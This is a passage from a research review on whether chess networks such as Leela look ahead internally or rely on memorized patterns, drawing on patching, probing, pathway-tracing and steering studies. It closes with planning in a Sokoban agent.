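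The corresponding experiment blocks that step. If a rook makes the third move, the researchers find all the rook heads and set to zero every weight that carries information from the rook's landing square to another square, except the square the rook comes from. This exception lets the network still represent the move itself. They used only puzzles whose main line continues after the third move. The knight sacrifice's line ends with mate on h4, so it illustrates the method but was not a test case.

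The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. This figure isn't comparable with the 10% for L12H12, because this intervention is far larger. For a rook, it removes about 1,800 weights across 29 heads. The controls are a better comparison. Blocking the same heads at a random square had little effect, and so did blocking the heads for the other two piece types at the correct square. For a rook move, the second control affects 49 knight and bishop heads, more than the main experiment does, so general damage to an important square can't explain the result. The network needs information about lines from h4 along which a rook, specifically, could move.

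Piece-movement heads probably also do many simpler jobs, such as tracking which pieces attack or defend each other on the present board. An intervention on them removes that information along with any information about future moves. Jenner and colleagues say that the heads they found do not fully account for how Leela looks ahead. They do not explain how the network identifies h4 as an important square, or how L12H12 comes to read from it. This is difficult partly because Leela has an unusual component that adjusts every head's weights using information from the whole board.

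The order of the computation is also unknown. Jenner told Filan that the network might start from a promising mate on h4 and compute how to prepare it, or start from each possible first move and compute a good continuation. The experiments are compatible with both.

### Reading the third move with a probe

The interventions show that h4 matters, but linking that result to a future move takes some interpretation. A probe can test more directly whether the network's state identifies that move. Jenner and colleagues modelled their probe on the attention head L12H12. An attention head computes a match between the states of two squares to determine where it reads, and the probe computes the same kind of match.

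Let *t*₁ be the square where the first move lands and *h_y* the state of square *y* after a given layer. The probe estimates the probability that the third move lands on *y* as

P(*t*₃ = *y* | *t*₁) = softmax_y ( *h_y*ᵀ *U*ᵀ *V* *h*_*t*₁ + *c* ).

The learned matrices *U* and *V* each turn a square's 768 numbers into a list of 32, and *c* is a learned constant. The dot product of the two lists gives a match score for each candidate square, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The probe is called *bilinear* because its score is linear in each of the two states separately. In the example, it receives g6 as the first landing square and should give h4 the highest probability. A second probe of the same form, with its own matrices, then predicts the starting square of the piece that moves to h4, which is d4.

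The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy mostly rose through the network and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. Random guessing among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so even the random network's states help the probe a little, presumably because they still contain the positions of the pieces. The paper's summary gives 92% as the accuracy for the third move, but the results section describes it as the accuracy for the landing square alone.

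The gap between 15% and 92% means that training put most of the relevant information there, but the network may not have already worked out the third move. It might instead store simpler facts, such as which squares near the king are weak and which pieces could reach them, from which the probe could learn to pick out the third move. The puzzles are also favourable, because in each one Leela would choose the correct third move if the position arose, and the opponent's reply is easy to predict.

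A stronger experiment would connect the probe to the network's behaviour. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the direction found by the probe often spoils Leela's play, but that random changes of similar size do as much damage. The team had no result in which adding a direction from the probe made Leela switch from one planned line to another. The probe and the interventions identify the same squares, but the researchers never showed that the probe reads the same information that L12H12 passes on.

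All three kinds of evidence extend only to the third move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) used the same modified network to study look-ahead beyond that.

### Puzzles that Leela gets wrong

Jenner and colleagues excluded the puzzles that Leela fails, because a network that fails might be following any one of many wrong lines. This left open whether look-ahead is absent in those cases. Sandmann and colleagues examined some of them by running the network normally up to a certain layer, zeroing everything that later layers would add, and having the output stage choose a move from the result.

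Played this way, Leela has a rating of 1082 after layer 10 and 1356 after layer 12, compared with 2268 for the full network. The network may have worked out more by these layers than the low ratings reflect, because the output stage reads only the squares of the move it is scoring and would miss anything still stored at other squares, such as h4.

In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer, but the network's final output favored a different move. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. In one of them, the winning move is a queen sacrifice on c8 that leads to mate. Its probability is 61.5% after layer 12 but only 28.7% in the final output, where a safe-looking capture on a7 has 63.7%. Leela's value output rates the position after the sacrifice as a certain win and the position after the capture as a loss with 99% probability.

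The researchers applied Jenner's filters again and obtained 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones. The signs of look-ahead appeared in both groups. In the forgotten puzzles, the third move's landing square was again unusually important in the middle and late layers, and its influence faded after layer 11. In over a tenth of them, removing the single weight in L12H12 lowered the correct move's log odds by at least 1.5. In 61.6% of cases, this had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. The average effects of the interventions were somewhat smaller, which is unsurprising when the correct move starts with a low probability.

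This extends the original result to positions in which Leela plays the wrong move. A tactical blunder is therefore weak evidence against look-ahead, since the network may have represented the winning line and then played a different move. The training target does not explain these errors, because the training search gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits when Sandmann and colleagues ran it on the forgotten puzzles.

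They attribute the forgetting to the last layers favouring safe moves, which is sensible in ordinary games but harmful when the answer is a sacrifice. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct line gives up material, and in 68.3% the network replaces a forcing move with a quiet one. To test this explanation, they steered Leela at layer 13 so that it put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

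The steering result is less conclusive than that figure suggests. Puzzles reward aggressive play by design, so steering toward aggression should help whether or not the network has already found the answer. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering also solved 34.4% of those that Leela had not solved at *any* layer. It recovered more of the forgotten ones in that set, 62.4%, as expected if Leela was already close to choosing the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues did not trace how the last layers produce the preference for safety, but their results make it likely that Leela's final choice combines look-ahead with heuristics that can outweigh it.

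## How far ahead Leela looks and whether it compares lines

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play to its third move. They left open whether Leela represents later moves and whether it compares different lines, as internal search requires. Cruz studied both questions with the same modified network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*.

### Labelling a line by its squares

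Jenner's results had depended on whether the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and longer lines allow more such cases. Cruz therefore labelled each puzzle by the squares its moves land on. The first landing square gets the number 1, and each new square gets the next number. In the knight sacrifice, the knight lands on g6 (1), the pawn captures it there (1) and the rook lands on h4 (2), so the puzzle belongs to set 112. In set 123, all three moves land on different squares. In set 11223, each of the opponent's two replies lands on the square the player has just moved to, and the fifth move lands on a new square. The labels ignore the pieces' starting squares, because patching those squares had almost no effect.

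Cruz used the roughly 22,000 puzzles from the original study for lines of up to five moves and a new set of about 2,200 puzzles for lines of seven moves. The seventh move is the player's fourth.

### The fifth and seventh moves

In most five-move sets, patching the fifth move's landing square lowers the log odds of the correct *first* move. The effect is strong in set 11223, moderate in 11234 and barely visible in 11233. The effect of patching the seventh move's landing square is small in every set, and Cruz places that move near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. Probe results are similar. In set 1123456, probe accuracy falls with each later move, and for the seventh it is only slightly better than on a network with random weights.

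The puzzles may explain part of this decline. To collect enough seven-move lines, Cruz relaxed the filter to let the weak comparison network give the correct first move a probability of up to 20%, so simple heuristics could solve more of these puzzles. Leela also had to favour just the first three moves of the line, not all seven, so it might have favoured a different line by the seventh move.

The results for the opponent's moves, the second and fourth in the line, remain puzzling. In set 12345, probes predicted both moves with high accuracy, yet patching their squares had no significant direct effect in any set. The probes were also less accurate on the fourth move than on the fifth, although a network that worked through the line in order would presumably settle the fourth move first. Perhaps Leela chooses a strong square for the fifth move without relying on one exact reply, but the probe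 may simply be worse at predicting the opponent's moves.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, loosely tests whether each further move requires more layers. The study used Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players and takes a skill rating as an input. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, attention heads in deeper layers came to matter more. This shift was larger for the solution move than for the network's best other move, by 0.15 layers in mates in one, 0.10 in mates in two and 0.12 in mates in three. The margins of error overlapped, and the difference did not grow with the length of the mate. However, Litman measured how depth changes with skill, not how many layers each mate takes.

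### One attention head at several distances

Cruz found that L12H12, the head that links h4 to g6 in the knight sacrifice, responds to a pattern of squares wherever it occurs in the line. In this pattern, AAC, the player moves to A, the opponent replies on A, and the player then moves to C. The head carries information back from C whether these are moves 1–2–3 or 3–4–5, and in some sets it does so weakly for 5–6–7. In set 11223, which contains the pattern twice, the head carries information mainly from the fifth move's square to the squares of both the third and first moves. The head responds less to ABC, where all three squares differ, and hardly at all to ACC, where the player captures on the square the opponent has just entered.

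A single mechanism that works at several distances is harder to explain as separate memorized rules for each distance. But the pattern has exceptions, such as set 12334, where the head should read from the fifth move's square but reads mostly from the third's. Cruz also formed the hypothesis from the same puzzles that support it, so it needs testing on new ones.

Another head, L12H17, has a similar role in longer lines. It matters more when no checkmate is near, while L12H12 matters more when the line ends in mate. Sandmann and colleagues later tested these heads on puzzles that Leela gets wrong. L12H17 and a third head, L13H3, behaved like L12H12, but two heads in layer 11 that Cruz had also examined had no visible effect.

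The experiment by Sandmann and colleagues also helps explain why removing a single attention weight in L12H12 often does little. They selected puzzles where the third move's square mattered and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Removing the weight in L12H12 knocked that move out of first place in 29.9% of cases. Removing the matching weight in L13H3 as well raised this to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% when they removed the strongest other weight in each head. Each head can partly make up for the loss of the other, so tests on one head at a time understate how much the network relies on this information.

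### Two lines at once

To find out whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz looked for positions where it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Within each line, Leela also had to give the expected reply and follow-up at least 70%. The main line could not end in mate, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Only 609 of about 4.06 million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions.

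A and B here are the two lines. Patching the square of B's third move often *raised* the odds of A's first move, and the same held with A and B swapped. This bears on internal search because a network that followed only line A would have no use for the square where B's third move lands. Patching the square of B's first move had a more consistent effect, but this is less informative because the output stage reads that square directly when it scores B.

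The comparison may be very simple, because the probabilities of all legal moves add up to 100%. Suppose A and B have equal scores and 50% each, and patching B's third-move square lowers B's score by 0.5. A's probability then rises to 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 62%, although nothing in the computation for A has changed. So the experiment is evidence that information about both lines affects the choice, but not that Leela compares them anywhere before its output. If look-ahead produces both scores, picking the higher one is still internal search in a minimal sense.

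The effects are also weak, smaller than in the single-line experiments, and they vary with the pattern of squares. Cruz shows results for four groups, which contain 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles. In half to two thirds of the puzzles, one of the first moves had a noticeable lead over the other, which may have hidden some of the effect.

In these positions, L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first within each line, but no significant information between lines. Cruz then tried positions with two first moves that each force mate in two. The Lichess database held none with the 112 pattern, so Cruz built a few by hand. In those, the head also connected the third-move square of one line with the first-move square of the other. Cruz takes this as a sign that Leela evaluates several winning lines in a sophisticated way. That interpretation seems too strong, since the head might match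 any mating square with any promising first square without distinguishing the lines. In one of these positions, Leela played neither mate.

Cruz concedes that the study cannot settle whether Leela's behaviour is "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching". If Leela were matching multi-move patterns for lines A and B, those patterns would compete at the output in the same way.

### Separate pathways in a newer network

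Patching a square replaces everything the network stores there. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) divided the computation more finely, using BT4, the stronger Leela network, which also has 15 layers.

The individual numbers inside a network usually take part in many unrelated computations, so they are hard to interpret one by one. Lin and colleagues trained a *sparse replacement layer* for the attention part and another for the feed-forward part of each layer. Each approximates its part's output using a few features from a stock of 16,384. Only 30 features can be active on a square at once, which encourages each feature to have one recognizable function. For example, one marks enemy knights, and another marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. The replacement layers are imperfect copies, and the descriptions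 of some tactical features were correct only about two thirds of the time when those features were active.

To trace a candidate move, the researchers remove each active feature's contribution and record how the move's probability changes. They keep the most influential features, then remove those one at a time to see which later features change. These features and the causal links between them form the move's *pathway*.

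BT4 rarely misses a mate in one, but it does in their main example. White's queen on h3 can capture the pawn on h7 with checkmate, because a bishop on d3 protects the queen there and Black's rook on f7 cannot reach h7. BT4 gives this move only 28.8%. Its highest-rated move is a pawn capture on g7, at 35.8%, and it gives a queen capture on d7 26.1%.

The pathway for the mating move contains the facts a chess player would look for. The probability of mate fell to 23.4% when Lin and colleagues cut the links that carry the bishop's influence from d3 to h7, and to 9.3% when they copied the rook-defence feature onto h7, as if the rook guarded the pawn.

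Surprisingly, removing White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate, raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but removing the feature that registers it raised the probability to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the pawn makes White's queen and king look safe, which biases the network toward cautious moves. Their direct tests of that explanation shifted probabilities by less than four percentage points, so it accounts for little of the increase.

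These probabilities are computed from scores, with each move's probability proportional to *e* raised to its score. Removing the pawn raised the mating move's score by 1.55 and lowered the pawn capture's by 4.55 and the queen capture's by 3.37. If only the two captures' scores had changed, the mating move's probability would still have risen to about 73%.

A mate in one requires no look-ahead beyond the current move. Lin and colleagues also traced a mate in two with the same sacrifice and follow-up as the example position. In the pathway for the knight's move to g6, features for a rook attack are active on h4, and a feature in the last layer carries that information to g6. This matches what Jenner and colleagues found in the older network. In a harder position, a pathway also included a plausible reply by Black, which the patching experiments had failed to show. The researchers selected and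 interpreted these individual cases themselves.

### Parallel moves or parallel lines?

To go beyond single cases, Lin and colleagues took the 100 most influential features for each of BT4's top two moves and measured

overlap = features in both sets / features in either set.

| Positions | Mean overlap | Features in common, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 of 100 |
| Top move leads by 80 points or more | 1.63% | 3 of 100 |
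| Top move leads by 20 points or less | 8.39% | 15 of 100 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 of 100 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | fewer than 1 of 100 |

Lin and colleagues also measured how much features influence each other. In positions with a clear favourite move, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, but features in the other move's pathway by only 1.8%. They conclude that the network reasons about candidate moves in parallel.

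The clearest figures come from the positions least relevant to whether Leela compares lines. When the top move leads by 80 percentage points, the second has at most 10%, so the network has almost rejected it. Close decisions are more relevant, and in those the top two moves share about five times as many features as they do in the lopsided positions. Lin and colleagues found that in the deeper layers the influential features gather on a move's starting and landing squares, and they note that the design of the output stage also encourages separation. A pathway may also consist entirely of facts about the present board, so separate pathways for two moves don't necessarily mean that the network follows two lines.

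Cruz's experiment does involve future squares, but with few positions and small effects. Together, the two studies are consistent with a network that scores its candidate moves mostly separately and selects among them at the output stage. A tree search also uses the best line to rate the position as a whole. Only Jenner's informal test with two routes to mate bears on that step, because it measured the network's single estimate of who is winning, where moves do not compete for probability. Jenner told Filan that a larger test was hard because it required finding many such puzzles automatically. Cruz's 609 positions do not solve that problem, since a Lichess puzzle normally has only one winning first move.

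## Look-ahead or memorized patterns: tests that could tell them apart

In the discussion under the online post by Jenner and colleagues, the commenter who proposed multi-move patterns argued that patching and probing cannot rule them out even in principle, because a pattern for the knight sacrifice needs the same information about h4 as look-ahead does. Distinguishing the two requires finding out how the network computed that information.

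A network that learned the conditions for each kind of sacrifice separately would need far more training examples than one that learned a general procedure for following moves. Almost every deep combination is new in its details, so memorized patterns should fail on many of them. But the commenter did not consider patterns crude, and in a fast game would check the conditions for the knight sacrifice and then play it instantly, without calculating the line.

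Jenner answered that some of Leela's attention heads seem to serve a broad range of positions, which separately memorized patterns would not obviously explain. The commenter accepted that patterns can draw on general circuits, such as one that computes whether a piece can reach a square, so the evidence of shared heads only partly resolves the disagreement.

### A test on composed problems

In September 2024 the same commenter published a test that used Leela's other output, its estimate of who will win. If Leela plays the first move of a mating line because it has found the mate, it should also rate the position as almost certainly won. If it plays the move because such moves often work, its estimate could be middling or low.

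The positions came from a collection of 193,704 chess problems kept by Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composers invent these positions and try to make the solutions hard to guess, so they look unlike Leela's training games and should expose poor generalization. The commenter removed problems with made-up rules and checked solutions with Stockfish, which left 54,424. In many of these, White wins easily and the only difficulty is to win quickly, which Leela was never trained to do. The commenter therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten White moves.

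Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of the problems and generally did better on the longer mates. Its average estimate of White's winning chances was about 40% in the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% in those it missed. Even among the solved problems, the estimate fell to about zero when White was far behind in material, whereas a person who had found a forced mate would disregard the material.

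The trend with length is weak evidence about how Leela finds the first move, because composers' taste may determine how hard that move is. The commenter expected calculation to get harder as mates get longer, and suggested that short problems have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer later moves to make interesting. In the ordinary mates that Miłosz and colleagues gave to BT4, longer mates did have harder first moves.

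The winning estimates are more of a challenge. The commenter concluded that Leela's skill probably comes mostly from pattern recognition, with look-ahead contributing occasionally at best, and considered a substantial role for calculation ruled out.

Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard. Leela might often get the first move right partly by luck, because a network can pick a natural-looking move without calculating the winning line. (Random guessing among 30 legal moves would succeed about 3% of the time.) Jenner's own experiments had excluded such cases by discarding puzzles in which a much weaker network favoured the right move. Jenner predicted that on the composed problems the weaker network would give the right move a non-trivial probability, and that Leela would be less confident and would often go wrong later in lines it had started correctly. Jenner also expected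 interventions on future squares to have smaller effects, and offered to check all this if the commenter shared the dataset.

The commenter had considered using a weaker model to filter the puzzles, but expected the objection that selecting puzzles small transformers fail and then reporting that a bigger one fails too would prove nothing. That is a fair worry about the success rate. It matters less for Leela's estimates of winning, because the filter could apply only to puzzles Leela solves, and the test would be whether its estimate rises once puzzles with natural-looking first moves are removed.

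By the end, Jenner and the commenter agreed on a good deal. Jenner found it plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. Their remaining disagreement was mostly conceptual. The commenter expected that at some point in training, a network that had learned a search procedure would start to discard stored knowledge. Small networks do something like this in *grokking*, when a network that has memorized its training examples later switches to a general rule. Jenner pictured a continuous range from a lookup table to a tree search with no heuristics, and saw no such turning point on it.

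Jenner and the commenter also failed to find an experiment for which they would clearly predict different results. The commenter suggested retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate, since look-ahead should transfer to them better than patterns would. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network, but mostly because the patterns it had already learned would help.

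### What Leela would play if it stopped early

In their truncated runs of Leela, Sandmann and colleagues adapt the *logit lens*, a technique that passes the state after a middle layer straight to the output stage. The original technique fails in Leela because the network rescales the numbers on every square after each layer, so a state from the middle is not in the form the output stage requires. They therefore keep the later layers' rescaling and remove only what those layers would add.

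This gives a full set of move probabilities for every layer. In the tournament between these versions, ratings rose from 351 before the first layer to 993 after layer 5, barely moved until layer 10, and then climbed steeply.

One of their puzzles is the familiar knight sacrifice with colours reversed. Black checks with the knight on g3, White's pawn takes it, and a rook mates on h6. The table gives Leela's probabilities for the correct move and its two main rivals:

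| After layer | Knight check on g3 | Queen check on g1 | Rook to h6 at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 6 | 27% | 23% | 3% |
| 9 | 19% | 49% | 9% |
| 11 | 39% | 22% | 28% |
| 12 | 28% | 3% | 52% |
| 13 | 49% | 2% | 10% |
| 14 (final output) | 88% | under 1% | under 1% |

Until layer 4, most of the probability goes to captures. After layers 9 and 10, the top move is a queen check that loses the queen. After layer 12, it is the rook move, which is the third move of the solution played too early. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that Leela ranks the move highly because it pins the pawn and threatens the king. The ranking could also be a by-product of look-ahead. If Leela stores the rook's later arrival on h6, an early readout might register it as a move to play now. That is only a guess from one puzzle, but researchers could check it across the dataset by counting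 how often the third move briefly ranks first when it is already legal.

### Winning moves that the last layers reject

Sandmann and colleagues studied forgotten puzzles, in which the correct first move ranks first after some middle layer but not in Leela's final output. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. Leela could therefore complete the solution to every puzzle they kept, even though it didn't rank the first move highest. In 45.6% of the puzzles the solution ends in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

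With so many layers to read from, the correct move could rank first in one of them by chance. But the probes and the single-weight ablation in L12H12 gave similar results on forgotten and solved puzzles, which is evidence against this. Sandmann and colleagues also estimated how often look-ahead occurs, counting it as present when patching the third move's landing square hurt the correct move more than 95% of patches on random squares did. By that standard, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 usable forgotten puzzles, while about 5% would be expected by chance.

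The joint ablation of L12H12 and L13H3 tests whether the network needs look-ahead, not just whether look-ahead is present. The test covered all 3,781 forgotten puzzles in which the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer, whether or not look-ahead counted as present. The ablation knocked that move out of first place in 32.2% of them, compared with 8.4% for the control. The true share that depends on look-ahead could be higher, since the information may travel by other routes. Ordinary heuristics may also have found many of these moves.

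Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the look-ahead mechanism works normally in forgotten puzzles. Their results support the claim that whatever happens in solved puzzles also happens in forgotten ones. But they used the same measurements as Jenner and colleagues, so the commenter's objection applies to their work too. A memorized pattern for the sacrifice, outweighed by a memorized preference for safety, could produce the same results.

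The rejection itself happens late. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step, so it is the final feed-forward step that overturns it. To see what changes in the late layers, Sandmann and colleagues used the evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older engine that scores positions by adding up readable quantities such as king safety and threats. For each term *c*, they averaged the change that every legal move *m* would cause, weighted by the layer's probability for that move:

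preference of layer ℓ for *c* = Σ_m π_ℓ(*m*) · [*c*(after *m*) − *c*(before *m*)].

Suppose a sacrifice lowers the player's king safety by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives the sacrifice 70% and the quiet move 30% has a weighted average of −25, while a layer that gives them 20% and 80% has an average of 0. Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favored moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. The late layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

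The steering experiment, which recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, tested whether this shift causes the rejections. The researchers computed the steering direction from ordinary game positions and chose its strength on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, so they tuned neither to the forgotten ones. On those 10,000, the network solved 519 additional puzzles with steering but failed 129 that it had solved without it. Steering in random directions helped much less.

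Of the forgotten solutions, 98.3% start with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so steering might work by making Leela favor such moves regardless of safety. Sandmann and colleagues found some support for this. The better an evaluation term separates these moves from others, the more forgotten puzzles its steering direction tends to recover (a correlation of 0.45). However, steering against concern for the opponent's threats recovered clearly more puzzles than this relation predicts. Caution in the late layers is probably a real cause of the forgetting, and a general preference for forcing moves may account for part of the 71.7%.

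### Why the training target is not to blame

Leela learned to match the results of tree searches. Sandmann and colleagues ran the same kind of search on the forgotten puzzles, and it visited the correct move most often in 99.4% of them. If these positions had come up in training, the target would almost always have favored the correct move.

The state before the last layer was closer to that target than the final output in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones. This is consistent with the network having learned a preference that reduces its error on average. Most positions in ordinary games do not call for a sacrifice, so a last layer that favours safe moves usually improves the output, but it also favours them in the rare positions where they are wrong.

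The complete engine's search mostly makes up for the forgetting, but a network that acts without search would have no such correction. The engine chose the correct first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when its search could examine eight positions, 92.0% with 128 positions, and 99.1% with 2,048.

### Two uses of the value output

Sandmann and colleagues also examined Leela's value output, and one of their findings seems to contradict the commenter's. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose. But a program outside the network plays both moves before Leela rates the positions, which makes the test a one-move explicit search. Leela therefore identifies the better position once it is on the board, but the result leaves open whether the network looked ahead to that position when choosing its move.

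The commenter had asked for Leela's estimate before any move. Sandmann and colleagues measured this too, so the two sets of puzzles can be put side by side:

| Puzzles | Average winning chance when Leela chooses the right move | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Composed problems | about 40% | about 30% |
| Filtered Lichess puzzles | 63.0% | 21.6% (forgotten puzzles only) |

The gap is about four times as wide in the filtered puzzles, as Jenner's reply would lead one to expect. It is still poor evidence of look-ahead, because a position's value depends on which moves the player is likely to choose:

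V(*s*) = Σ_m π(*m* | *s*) · V(position after *m*).

In forgotten puzzles, Leela gives the solution move an average probability of 16.9% and estimates about a 75.7% chance of winning after it. Multiplied together, these figures contribute 12.8 percentage points to the overall chance of winning. The other moves bring the total to 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that Leela's value output gives directly. That output is low largely because Leela is unlikely to play the winning move. In solved puzzles, Leela's median probability for the right move is 79.5%, so a high value estimate is also expected.

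This weakens the commenter's inference. Suppose Leela gives the right move in a composed problem a probability of 50%, with an 80% chance of winning after that move and no chance otherwise. Its estimated chance of winning would be 40%, and we could not tell from that number alone whether Leela had represented the mate. In the forgotten puzzles, a low estimate occurs alongside the usual signs of look-ahead.

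The commenter's broader conclusion, that Leela relies mostly on patterns, still looks right, and Jenner largely agrees. Heuristics can outweigh look-ahead, so finding look-ahead in a position isn't enough to predict Leela's move. In about 27% of the 32,249 filtered puzzles in the two sets, Leela dropped a correct move that it had earlier ranked first. The filter required more confidence on solved puzzles than on these, which probably inflates that share.

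### Leaving a tactic out of training

To tell look-ahead from memorized patterns, researchers would need to control what the network sees in training. A commenter on Jenner's post proposed a thought experiment that does this. Researchers train a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate, but they remove one tactical motif from the mate labels while keeping it in the move labels. A network that looks ahead could still find the mate by following the moves it has learned, whereas one that relies on memorized patterns would never have learned to connect the motif with mate.

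Jenner expected the mate prediction to survive for a narrow motif but was unsure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates, in which a rook or queen traps the king behind its own pawns. Jenner added that the result would depend on how much computation the two outputs share. This is a serious problem for the design, because if the shared layers already mark a move as crushing, the mate output could use that mark without any look-ahead.

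The nearest existing experiment removed whole positions from the training data. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of 270 million parameters on Stockfish's preferred moves, after deleting about 2.5 million positions that only pawn promotion can produce, such as boards with three white queens. Counting only complete solutions, the network solved 54.7% of puzzles with such boards and 58.8% of ordinary ones. It therefore copes well with unfamiliar sets of pieces, but a third queen attacks the same way as the first, so most memorized tactics would still apply.

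Stranger boards gave worse results and were harder to interpret. On boards with two kings, a few white rooks and up to 15 white knights, the network's move was among Stockfish's ten best only 13.8% of the time. In Fischer random chess, its rating on Lichess was about the same as in ordinary chess, whereas a smaller network from Ruoss and colleagues had lost 515 points. But against weakened versions of Stockfish, the network of Mészáros and colleagues fell from third place out of six to fifth. They suspect that the Lichess rating hid this weakness because human opponents also rely on familiar openings. Tests like these change too many things at once to isolate look-ahead.

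A more decisive experiment would remove a single exception from the training data, such as the bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the rook's mate. Researchers would train one copy of Leela's network on the full data and another on data that includes bishops blocking checks elsewhere and unblocked mates on the h-file, but no bishop blocking a mate on the h-file. The second dataset would also have to omit positions from a few moves before such a block, because their search results already take it into account.

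Both networks would then face pairs of boards with and without the bishop. If the second network rejected the knight sacrifice about as reliably as the first when the bishop was present, a memorized exception could not explain that result. If it kept sacrificing the knight, that would strongly support the memorized-pattern explanation. Repeating the experiment with larger omissions, up to every blocked rook mate, would measure how far the mechanism generalizes, which is needed to place it on Jenner's continuous range. Patching h6 would also test whether the network represents the opponent's defence, which the earlier patching experiments could not establish.

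This would take a lot of compute, since every omission requires a new training run. Researchers could use less by testing the existing Leela network on artificial boards. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), a study of language models, the researchers placed pieces at random and used few pawns, because pawn structure carries most of the familiar patterns. Adding or removing one blocking piece on such boards would test the same ability. Leela might fail because it plays poorly on such boards, however, so researchers would also need to check that it can still find a mate in one there.

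## Evidence from small networks whose planning can be read: Sokoban and tree puzzles

Researchers understand only parts of how Leela uses future moves. In a recurrent agent that learned to play Sokoban from reward alone, they have traced much of the route-building to individual weights. A small transformer trained on correct answers to find paths through trees uses an algorithm simple enough to follow layer by layer.

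### Why Sokoban punishes short-sighted moves

The player in Sokoban moves up, down, left or right and pushes a box by walking into it. There is no way to pull a box, so one that ends up in a corner stays there. The standard training levels cover 8 × 8 squares. The level below is much smaller, with walls all round it and the player starting in the top left corner:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
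|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | player | | | |
| Row 2 | | box | | |
| Row 3 | | | wall | |
| Row 4 | | | | target |

The box has two shortest routes to the target: down, down, right, right, or right, right, down, down. If there is a second wall in row 4, column 3, two pushes down bring the box closer to the target but make the level unsolvable. The box is then against the bottom wall, so the player cannot get below it to push it up. The second wall blocks it on the right and occupies the square from which the player would have to push it left. A player who simply reduces the distance to the target can make this mistake, and can avoid it only by considering the third push before making the second.

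### An agent that improves with time to think

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent that most later studies examine. Its network has three layers, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. These 32 numbers belong to 32 *channels*, so each channel holds one number for every square. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours using small grids of weights, called *kernels*, which are the same everywhere on the board. The network runs its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a *tick*. It also carries its internal state over to the next move, so it can build a plan over several moves, whereas Leela starts again in every position.

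The agent received rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, and a small penalty for each step. Its design does not mimic a planning algorithm. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels. A large image-recognition network trained in the same way solved 96%, and two networks whose structure did imitate planning algorithms solved 57% and 56%. The agent trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

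Good heuristics might achieve all of this, so Guez and colleagues also tested whether trained agents played better with more time, as a planning algorithm should. They made the agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the network more computation on an unchanged board. The agents then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker agent had failed ten times in a row. A simpler recurrent network did not improve.

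The benefit from extra steps is better evidence of planning than a high solve rate, because a lookup table gives the same answer however long it runs. But each kernel carries information only one square at a time, so the extra steps might help only by letting distant parts of the board influence one another. The network has a shortcut that spreads a summary of each channel across the whole board, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. To decide between the two explanations, researchers had to find out what changes inside the network while the agent stands still.

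### Routes that probes can read

Bush and colleagues trained an agent of the same design and looked for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either could also be "never". These facts depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after the level had played out.

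Each of their probes took as input only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer and had 160 weights, far too few to solve a puzzle. These probes did much better than probes given the board itself. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to a probe's input barely helped, so the network stores its plan for a square mostly at that square. Leela similarly stores information about a future move at the square where the piece will land.

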